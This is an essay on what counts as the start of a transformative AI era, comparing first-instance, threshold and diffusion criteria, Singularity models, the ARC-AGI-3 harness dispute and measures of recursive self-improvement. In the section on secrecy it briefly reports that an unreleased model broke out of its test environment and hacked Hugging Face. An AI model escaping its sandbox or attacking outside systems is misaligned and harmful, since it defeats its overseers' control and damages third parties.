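# Dating the Start of a Transformative AI Era: First Instances, Threshold Shares and Full Diffusion

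## What is being dated

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. People disagree about when an era of such AI will start, and in 2026 some announced that the Singularity, an older and related idea, had already begun. Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve. But two people could agree on every fact about AI and still give different years, because they count different events as the start. Suppose both accept that a laboratory system first did a skilled job in some year, that firms could buy it for less than a worker's wage three years later, that half of all firms used it six years after that, and that economic growth picked up after another ten years. If one dates the era from the laboratory result and the other from the rise in growth,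 their dates are nineteen years apart.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly philosophical. It attributes them to disagreements about whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technical progress will stay exponential. Even if everyone settled those questions, people would still disagree about when the era starts, because they mean different things by "the start".

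### The Singularity

The Singularity is a supposed point after which machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to predict or follow. Definitions differ, and Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories. They trace the idea back to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and expected the curve of progress to look like a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history.

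The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of machines that improve machines to this discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument contains two events that one could date, the first such machine and the explosion, but he had little reason to separate them because he thought the first would certainly lead to the second.

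The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the decisive event, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from a computer, a network that might "wake up", people merging closely enough with their machines to count as superhuman, or biologists improving the brain. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed, and he would not have called that a Singularity however rich it made people.

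In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil expected machines to match the range of human intelligence within 25 years. He called this only the precursor to the Singularity, when machines would redesign themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow. He dated the Singularity to 2045, and expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote.

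The sum behind 2045 is worth following, because it shows how much a date can owe to a choice of threshold. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructed it from the book:

- In the early 2030s a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
- The world by then spends about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, which is 10⁹ lots of a thousand dollars, so each year adds at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
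- All living human brains together also run at about 10²⁶.
- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars buys 10²⁶, so at the same spending a year's output is about 10³⁵, or a billion times the human total.

By Kurzweil's figures, yearly machine output matches humanity's in the early 2030s. He declined to call that the Singularity because he did not think it a profound enough expansion of intelligence. AI Impacts replied that it is unclear why the events of the mid-2040s would transform human capability but those of the early 2030s would not, and suggested that the billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound. The objection seems right, since one could accept every number in the list and still date the Singularity more than a decade earlier. The test has also changed. The publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil still gives 2045, but as the year by which people will be able to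 connect their brains to AI and increase their intelligence a millionfold.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) thinks that careful accounts of the singularity share three features. The first is acceleration, a rising rate of growth in something such as computing power or economic output. The second is discontinuity, a turning point beyond which earlier ways of understanding events stop working, much as an observer cannot see past the edge of a black hole. The third is superintelligence, meaning minds so far above ours that measures such as IQ become meaningless. These features help to sort the accounts, but they do not yield a year, because acceleration may go on for centuries and Eden allows the turning point to last anything from a few hours to several decades. He also reports that one critic, the physicist Eric Chaisson, accepts acceleration and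 superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, so Chaisson could agree that superintelligent machines had arrived and still deny that a singularity had occurred.

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, the economist Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) tried to make "singularity" precise by defining a weak form, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong form, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. In his worked example, machine intelligence (A) starts at a hundredth of the human level (I), and he uses processor performance, which doubles every eighteen months, as a proxy for it. While human engineers do the work, A grows exponentially according to dA/dt = kIA and reaches I, the threshold for the weak singularity, after about 10 years. Machines then take over the engineering, so A replaces I and the equation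 becomes dA/dt = kA². Growth is now hyperbolic, and A approaches infinity after another 2.16 years, which puts the strong singularity about 12 years from the start.

The two-year gap is small, but it depends on the assumptions. Kendiukhov also considers a case in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence. Growth is then still faster than exponential, but A stays finite at every date, so the weak singularity would arrive without the strong one ever following. He acknowledges that no physical system reaches infinity, and he treats it as an idealisation that marks a change of regime. Using infinity as the marker settles arguments about which level of intelligence should count, because a quantity growing to infinity passes every level, but nobody could ever observe an infinite value.

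### AGI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. This definition is about what a system can do, so an AGI that was never used outside its laboratory would still count.

"Transformative AI" is meant to refer to AI's effects, whereas "AGI" and "superintelligence" refer to its capabilities, as the AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry explains. The best-known definition comes from Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wanted to set aside questions such as whether machines are conscious and concentrate on impact. The impact has to be enormous, and he compared it with the largest changes in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A later Coefficient Giving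 note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, separates this sense from looser talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

The contrast needs some qualification, because Karnofsky gave a second and more detailed definition that brings capabilities back in. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets any one of these descriptions:

- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
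- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The description about jobs refers to what machines could do at a certain price, so they could meet it while every worker still had a job. Karnofsky wrote that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, although he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. The year in which transformative AI arrives may therefore depend on which definition a reader uses.

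Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that writers were using "transformative AI" for very different amounts of change, and proposed three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, which the paper defines as change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

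| Level | The change it could bring | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life, with a pervasive rise in productivity as a key sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
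| Radically transformative AI | The same breadth, and extreme enough to shift the main measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's threshold for transformative AI corresponds to the radical level in this scheme, so "transformative AI" is much easier to reach here than under his definition. None of the levels requires a particular machine. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it plausible that the AI of their day could reach the narrow level by spreading, for example through mass surveillance, without any technical advance. They also doubted that any technology had ever caused a radical transformation alone. If a cluster of technologies causes one, there may be no single system that started the era.

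However, they define each level by the *potential* for change, because nobody can be sure beforehand what a technology will do. A system could therefore qualify in the year someone builds it, even if the change comes decades later or never. Growiec and Prettner (2026) allow a similar gap between a technology's existence and its effects. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they describe transformative AI as algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than people and so, "if implemented", fully automate labour. They regard this as a somewhat higher bar than AGI, and they note that some prominent voices say AGI is already here while transformative economic effects are yet to come, which are compatible claims.

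### From first instance to aggregate effect

Much has to happen before a machine that could change the world does so. Laying out the steps in order helps because we can date each one separately.

1. **A system first does the thing**, perhaps once, in a laboratory, at a cost no customer would pay. The first-instance criterion starts the era here, when the first system or event of the defining kind exists.
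2. **The thing becomes available at a competitive price.** This is the point of Karnofsky's clause about costs. A machine that does an accountant's work for a hundred times an accountant's salary leaves accountants where they were.
3. **People and firms adopt it**, which means only that they use it at all. A threshold criterion starts the era when a stated share of them has done so, and the full-diffusion criterion waits for nearly everyone whom the technology could affect.
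4. **Adopters use it deeply.** A firm that drafts one letter a month with AI and a firm that has rebuilt its whole business around AI both count as adopters. A threshold can apply to this link too, as a share of tasks or of output.
5. **Aggregates change**, such as national productivity or economic growth. The trend-break criterion starts the era when a measured growth rate shifts lastingly to a new level.

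Economists have reason to expect long gaps in the later part of the chain. They call technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers "general purpose" because nearly every sector can use them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that such technologies often raise productivity substantially only after many complementary inventions. Growiec and Prettner add that firms may have to reorganise their work to use AI, and that aggregate productivity may stagnate or even fall before it rises.

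The chain is a simplification, and its links need not come in this order. Nuclear weapons altered relations between the great powers without wide adoption. AI that does scientific research could plausibly change aggregates while only a few laboratories use it, if their discoveries spread by other routes. The first link can also feed back on itself through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. This is again Good's argument, and if the loop is fast enough, all the links happen almost at once. Vinge placed the post-human era perhaps a month or two, perhaps a day or two, after the decisive event. Anyone who expects that has little need to choose a criterion, because all the criteria would give nearly the same date, but the choice matters more if the later links follow slowly.

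### Events, processes and eras

Some of the confusion comes from dating events, processes and eras in the same way. An event happens at a particular time, as when a system first passes a given test. A process, such as the spread of a technology or an intelligence explosion, goes on over time and has a rate. An era is a period of history that people define by what is generally true during it. Eden found that writers on the Singularity disagreed about whether they meant an event or a period. Growiec and Prettner use "Singularity" for a state in which the global economy no longer needs human input.

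The start of an era is usually a label that someone attaches to part of a process, rather than a distinct event. Historians have no agreed day for the start of the industrial revolution and don't seem to need one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place the revolution in Britain from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century. They also reproduce a list of five technological transformations since 1770. They date the start of the latest, the convergence of computers and telecommunications, to 1983 in their text and 1980 in their table, but their argument doesn't depend on the difference.

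Such a term is vague in the philosophical sense, meaning that it has clear cases on either side but no sharp line between them. Britain was not an industrial society in 1700 and was one by 1900, but no single steam engine made the difference. If the AI era has not begun when a million firms depend on the technology, it is hard to believe that one more firm begins it, but anyone who repeats that step often enough will conclude that the era can never begin. Knowing the exact number of firms on every day of the century would not solve this problem. Vagueness differs from ambiguity, where a word has several meanings. Eden points out that "the Singularity" can refer either to superintelligent machines or to people who have enhanced their own minds. A speaker can remove that ambiguity by saying which is meant, but either meaning will still have a blurred boundary.

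A criterion draws the line by stipulation. It has to fix a quantity, a level, a population and usually a duration, so that one odd year does not count. An example is more than half of the firms in a country using AI every month for two years running. Once these are fixed, the date is a matter of measurement. The stipulation can be criticized only for its usefulness, since there is no hidden boundary for it to match. It should agree with the clear cases, be measurable, and track whatever made people care about the era. These demands conflict. Kendiukhov's infinity is perfectly sharp but cannot be measured. Karnofsky's figure of half the world's wages is at least roughly measurable, but nobody could give a reason why 49% would leave the world in the old era.

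## Dating by the first instance

The first-instance criterion dates the era from the arrival of the first system of the right kind, even if nobody has yet bought it, copied it or heard of it. The best argument for the criterion is causal. If one such system is enough to bring about cheap copies, wide use and faster growth, then anyone who dates the era from one of those is waiting for the effects of something that has already happened. Epidemiologists look for the first case of an epidemic for much the same reason.

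Good and Vinge assumed that the first machine to exceed human intelligence would be enough to set off runaway improvement. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) predicted that AI would exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he thought a runaway improbable. One of his reasons is that doing a task well differs from being able to get better at it. For example, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but people had made all the improvements to deep learning itself.

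Another of Walsh's reasons is diminishing returns. Suppose a machine's first redesign adds half of its original intelligence, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Its intelligence is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, so it can improve itself forever without reaching twice its starting level. Walsh also asks why runaway improvement should begin at the human level of intelligence, which is a wide range and not a point.

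His speech example is out of date, since AI companies now use models to help build new ones. But his logical point still holds, because showing that a machine exists doesn't show that it suffices for everything else. If it doesn't suffice, the first such machine still has a date, but it is hard to see why an era should start there.

### A formal metric for the Singularity

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) wanted to replace opinions about when the Singularity will arrive with a measurement. They define the Singularity as the arrival of an AGI that surpasses people and can improve itself in a loop, with effects beyond human control. They set three conditions: someone achieves AGI, the AGI replicates, and it becomes visible. They call the first condition necessary and the other two sufficient. That can't be quite right, because an AGI must exist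 before it can replicate or be seen, so the sensible reading is that the three conditions are sufficient together.

On this reading, the Singularity arrives on the latest of three dates. If a laboratory finishes an AGI in March, runs a second copy in June, and lets the public find out the following January, the first condition alone gives a date of March. Adding replication moves it to June, and adding visibility moves it to January. The replication condition is useful because it excludes a machine that someone builds once and then switches off for good. Visibility is harder to defend. A hidden AGI that had spent those months making discoveries would already have changed the world, and the condition would delay the date only because people had not noticed. The visibility condition makes more sense if an "era" has to be a period that people know they are living in.

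However, Lara and colleagues date the start by the existence of AGI alone, because they regard the other two conditions, replication and visibility, as assured. For replication, they rely on von Neumann, who showed in 1948 how a machine could copy itself. For visibility, they argue that secrets leak, and cite a verse in which a secret shared by four people gets out. The support for both assumptions is thin. Von Neumann's result shows that self-copying is possible but doesn't establish when it will happen, and a proverb is poor evidence that laboratories couldn't keep AGI secret.

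The metric itself works as follows. The paper lists nine kinds of ability:

- building a higher intelligence out of simpler intelligent parts
- solving problems
- learning
- creativity
- seeking purposes
- reasoning
- proactivity, or the initiative to find interesting problems
- overcoming apparent contradictions
- resolving ambiguity

It then lists seven achievements in AI, among them Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Watson's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Each ability starts with a probability of 0.5, and each achievement may raise it through Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

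P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / [P(e | h) P(h) + P(e | not h) P(not h)]

For learning, for example, the probability of the hypothesis stays at 0.5 after Deep Blue, then rises to 0.9 after a program that taught itself Atari games, 0.981 after AlphaGo and 0.999 after AlphaZero. The AlphaGo step fits Bayes' rule. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If AlphaGo's success has a probability of 0.85 when the hypothesis is true and 0.15 when it is false, the odds are multiplied by about 5.7. They become 51 to 1, which is a probability of 0.981. The arithmetic is correct, but inputs such as 0.85 are the researchers' own judgements, so the result still depends on opinion.

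Averaging the nine final values gives 0.834, which Lara and colleagues report as an 83% chance that AGI will come about. An average is the wrong operation here. If an AGI needs all nine abilities, the chance of getting all of them cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one. None of the seven achievements bears on proactivity or on overcoming contradictions, so both stay at 0.5, and the chance of AGI can be no higher than that. If the abilities were independent, the chance would be the product of the nine values, about 0.14.

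More importantly for dating, the paper's 83% is a probability that AGI will come about some day, and the paper concedes that no simple calculation leads from it to a year. The metric also can't be used to tell when AGI has arrived, because the paper gives no value at which AGI counts as present. The first-instance criterion needs a yes-or-no answer about a particular system, which this probability does not provide.

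### Uneven ability

Machines have improved unevenly, which makes it harder to say whether the first instance has occurred. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, describes current AI as very good at coding and mathematical proofs but much weaker at commonsense reasoning, and thinks a true AGI would have to be good at all cognitive tasks. A system with such uneven abilities passes some tests and fails others, so someone has to decide which abilities count and how many of them a system needs.

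Marcus and Brundage made those decisions in public in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet on ten tasks published on 30 December 2024. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known sceptic about current AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as near the limit of what the most proficient people can do, which matches the order of their list.

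| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
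| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level scientific discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and both men agreed that eight would be strong evidence that the "general" in AGI had been achieved. A separate program for each task would not count, although some tailoring is allowed. A panel of judges may also credit a task that no system has attempted if they think it feasible at modest cost, which the bet suggests means about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges could therefore decide that AI has an ability before any system has demonstrated it.

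A system must do at least eight tasks to win the bet. The first two groups contain only six, so it has to do at least two that defeat nearly everyone. Matching ordinary adults at their four tasks, and lawyers and programmers at theirs, is therefore not enough. A system could still win without being able to follow a film. The list also leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet doesn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. Anyone who thinks human-level ability includes cooking will presumably get a later date.

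When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Marcus said he would like to see it try the ten tasks and that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes the remark. Marcus is a party to the bet, and his claim looks open to challenge on the video-game task, given how Astra had just performed on a benchmark of unfamiliar games.

#### Two scores for one model

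ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system into simple turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a press briefing that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era".

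The foundation had run Astra with two harnesses and published both results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can see, use and remember. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored the 99.9% with the other harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Memory seems to have mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra still scored 96.7% with the second harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

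OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded the private reasoning of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The complaint is fair, because human players can remember their plans between moves. ARC Prize wants a common standard for comparing companies and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. It now publishes both scores.

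Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate a model's improvement. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, did this. On the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

ARC Prize, which built the test, did not take either score as proof that Astra was an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation had warned when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI, and it repeated after Astra's results that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It was cautious even though Astra, at its highest effort on the second harness, needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

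Even on this one benchmark, "human level" has more than one value. It is 100% when measured by whether people can solve the games at all. But the scoring also rewards efficiency, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. Astra scored 62.7% on a different set of games, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model could beat the average tester and still seem far below human level if the standard is 100%.

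The dispute also affects which system counts as first. If a model and its harness together count as the instance, Astra may have a predecessor. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that had scored 30.2% in July, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A better harness next year might show that an even older model could have done it too, so the date of a first instance can become earlier after it has been announced.

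#### The claim that it has already happened

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) put the first instance earlier still. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February, seven months before Astra, they argued that existing systems already qualify. According to the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), they think Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test machines by conversation, would have accepted today's AI as intelligent, since it does many of the clever things people do and the best systems are not confined to one kind of problem. The post criticises them for treating "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as interchangeable, and expresses doubt that their question was a good one.

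In a longer reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse them of lowering the standard for AGI. They say AGI originally meant robust competence across many environments, including new ones, and that success on tests does not establish this because very different processes can produce similar outputs. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even photographs they have never seen, but nobody credits pigeons with general reasoning. The reply also cites a 2025 experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin, people withheld judgment while the models stayed confident. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, goes further and denies that human minds and language models can be compared directly.

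The point about outputs is a good reason to test systems in unfamiliar conditions, but a less convincing reason to ignore what they do. Experiments on 2025 models are also weak evidence about Astra. In any case, the disagreement is mostly over what the word requires. Chen and colleagues put the first instance before February 2026, Brockman puts it at about September 2026, and Marcus thinks it has not happened yet, but all three could be judging from the same test results.

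A defender of the criterion can answer that most of these tests measure the wrong abilities. The argument for dating by the first machine was that it sets off everything else, so only the abilities that let it do so matter. If the trigger is AI research, a system counts if, and only if, it can do all of that research, regardless of how well it understands jokes in a film or writes screenplays. I think this is the right reply, but it requires the defender to stop describing the machine as "human-level" and specify which ability is the trigger. Research is also a bundle of tasks, and a system may be better at some than others.

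### Secrecy

A first instance may exist for some time before outsiders know about it. Developers routinely keep such secrets for weeks or months, though Lara and colleagues thought this impossible. According to Live Science, the public learned in July 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model became known because of the attack, and one with the same abilities that attacked nobody might have stayed secret.

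A first instance can be hard to date even after the system is released. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, offered it first to a limited set of organisations, and kept its most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Most users therefore cannot check what the full system does. The developers may not know either. GPT-5.6 Sol was already in OpenAI's products when the company found that two settings tripled its score on the public games, so an ability can go unmeasured in a product that customers use every day.

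A defender of this method would reply that an event and its discovery have separate dates. A secret treaty binds its signatories before anyone publishes it, and historians can correct the record later. Brockman seems to have had something like this in mind. He told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at "about this time", according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age.

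The reply works well for a historian, since an error of a few months is small when the rival dates lie decades apart. It works less well for a government that wants to act when the era starts, because it may learn the date a year late. If the system changed everything within weeks, its effects would reveal it. The start is harder to detect in the intermediate case, where a laboratory uses the system only to speed up its own research and outsiders see nothing except a run of unusually good products.

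### Forerunners that changed little

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands, in 1712. A jet of water cooled the steam in its cylinder, leaving a partial vacuum, and air pressure pushed the piston down. This also cooled the cylinder, so the steam for the next stroke had to reheat it. The engine wasted so much coal that it was economical mainly at mines, especially collieries, where fuel was cheap.

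James Watt noticed how much steam a Newcomen engine wasted while he was repairing a model of one in Glasgow in the 1760s. He designed an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. He patented the design in 1769, and the first engines built to it entered commercial use in 1776, 64 years after Newcomen's. Watt's engines did not turn wheels, and so drive machinery in mills, until the 1780s. Newcomen's engine was useful to miners throughout, but someone who dated the age of steam power from 1712 would have waited two generations for most of what the phrase suggests. The 1712 engine was also not clearly the first instance, since Thomas Savery had patented a steam pump in 1698 and Hero of Alexandria described a ball spun by steam in the first century.

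If the defining kind of engine is one that can drive machinery at a reasonable cost almost anywhere, the first instance is Watt's engine of the 1780s, not Newcomen's, and the long wait disappears. But people could write that definition only in hindsight. It also adds price and usefulness to the criterion, much as Karnofsky's clause about the cost of human workers does, and so moves the date from the first link of the chain towards the second.

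A better reply is that steam engines did not design steam engines. They helped miners reach the coal that fuelled more engines, but half a century passed before a person noticed the wasted heat and found a way to reduce it. A machine of the kind Good imagined would look for such faults itself. The steam engine is therefore a poor precedent if AI can improve AI, but a good one if Walsh is right that being able to do a task does not make a system able to improve at it.

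AI may already have had forerunners of this sort. Lara and colleagues credited AlphaZero, in 2017, as the first to show that an AI could improve on its own, since it learned Go by playing against itself. Under a careless definition of self-improving AI, the era would start with AlphaZero, even though it improved only at board games and people still had to design its successors.

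## Dating by AI's speed-up of its own development

Many people date the era from the start of recursive self-improvement, which Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to set off, rather than from any one system. They need to know only whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, not whether a system that can't follow a film counts as human-level. If the speed-up has begun and it lasts, the later stages could arrive much sooner than past trends suggest.

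The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) became fashionable in 2026, which *RSI Is the New AGI* attributes to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much of the company's own engineering its models now do. But people mean different things by it. In a July note, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people use it for any feedback in which a model's abilities help build better models. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Anthropic uses it only for AI that improves itself with no people involved.

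Asking only whether a technology helps to improve itself is too weak a test. Programmers have used compilers, which turn human-written code into instructions a machine can run, to build better compilers since the 1950s. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that almost any technology in human history would pass. Requiring the technology to be AI makes the test only slightly stricter, since Anthropic's staff were already copying short pieces of code from early chatbots between 2023 and 2025. When Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", he meant that researchers and models were working together on the next models, according to *2027*, in the newsletter The Random Archivist.

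Cunningham and colleagues ask about "self-sustaining acceleration" instead of using the phrase. They mean that AI can speed up progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. That leaves at least four events that could be called the start.

| Test | What has to happen | Date, on evidence up to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | AI does some useful work in building better AI | 2023–2025 at Anthropic; the 1950s if compilers count |
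| Leadership | AI leads a stated share of the research | Around August 2026 for a quarter of Anthropic's research; no date yet for half |
| Acceleration | AI improves faster than it used to | April 2024 on a public index; about October 2025 on Anthropic's own |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs | None yet, on a very uncertain calculation |

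### The feedback condition

A simple formula shows why contribution is not enough. Let A be the capability of AI systems, L the research effort that goes into improving them, and g the growth rate of A. Suppose that

g = c·Lᵃ·A⁻ᵇ

where c is a constant. The exponent a gives the returns to effort. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and if a is below 1, extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work and the gain is smaller. The exponent b gives the rate at which ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI, growth slows as capability rises.

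If AI does the research, so that L rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to Aᵃ⁻ᵇ. This rate rises with capability only if a exceeds b. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. Kendiukhov's equation for machines that do their own engineering, dA/dt = kA², is the case in which a = 1 and b = 0, so he assumes that ideas never get harder to find.

If a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, each doubling of capability multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power 0.3, or about 1.23, so the next doubling takes only 81% as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 9.7, 7.9 and 6.4 months, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 64 months. The formula gives infinite capability at that point, so, like Kendiukhov's, it is an idealisation.

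If a stays at 0.8 but ideas get harder to find more quickly, with b = 1.1, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, so the first four take 12, 14.8, 18.2 and 22.4 months. AI does all the research in this case too. Capability never stops growing, but there is no explosion, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

The assumption that effort rises in proportion to capability is also generous while people still do much of the work. If a 10% gain in capability adds only about 5% to total research effort, the exponent a is in effect halved, from 0.8 to 0.4. That is below 0.5, so growth in the first example would slow. AI can therefore make progress faster than it would have been without AI, even if the loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating.

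Computing power sets another limit. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so AI researchers with too few chips would spend most of their time waiting. In the extreme case, research effort and computing power are useful only in fixed proportions, so smarter researchers add nothing once chips run short. With b = 0.5, the growth rate then falls by 29% each time capability doubles. To hold growth steady in the first example, the laboratory would need 54% more computing power for each doubling.

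Nobody knows how close reality is to this extreme. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which suggests experiments matter a lot. They also report that the one attempt to measure how far researchers can substitute for experiments was inconclusive. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the limit may not bind soon. But if the acceleration depends on those extra chips, it is self-sustaining in the strict sense only if AI's own improvement generates the money to buy them. Cunningham and colleagues also model this wider loop and think it would run more slowly.

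### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads". The Random Archivist reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, when Claude at least collaborated with the researchers on more than 90% of the work.

Anthropic used its own models to do the rating, which weakens the index. If Claude overrates its own part, the level is too high, and if newer versions judge more generously than older ones, the trend is overstated too. A quarter of the research tasks may also not amount to a quarter of the progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers told METR's staff in the autumn that research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions. An index that gave more weight to the most valuable work might well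 have been below 26%.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. By August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This is again the company's own measurement, and it counts how long the agents run rather than how much they find out. According to Help Net Security, a person still had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

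The same OpenAI report includes a chart of spending on coding agents, reproduced in Willison (2026). Daily spending per researcher was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A company spends that much only if it expects a return, so the chart is decent evidence that the agents contributed to the research, but it does not show how much they sped it up.

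OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists the abilities that trigger extra safeguards, also sets a formal threshold for self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" if it helps every researcher about as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. "Critical" requires fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. By that wording, High requires AI to contribute a great deal to research, but only Critical involves AI leading the research or accelerating it.

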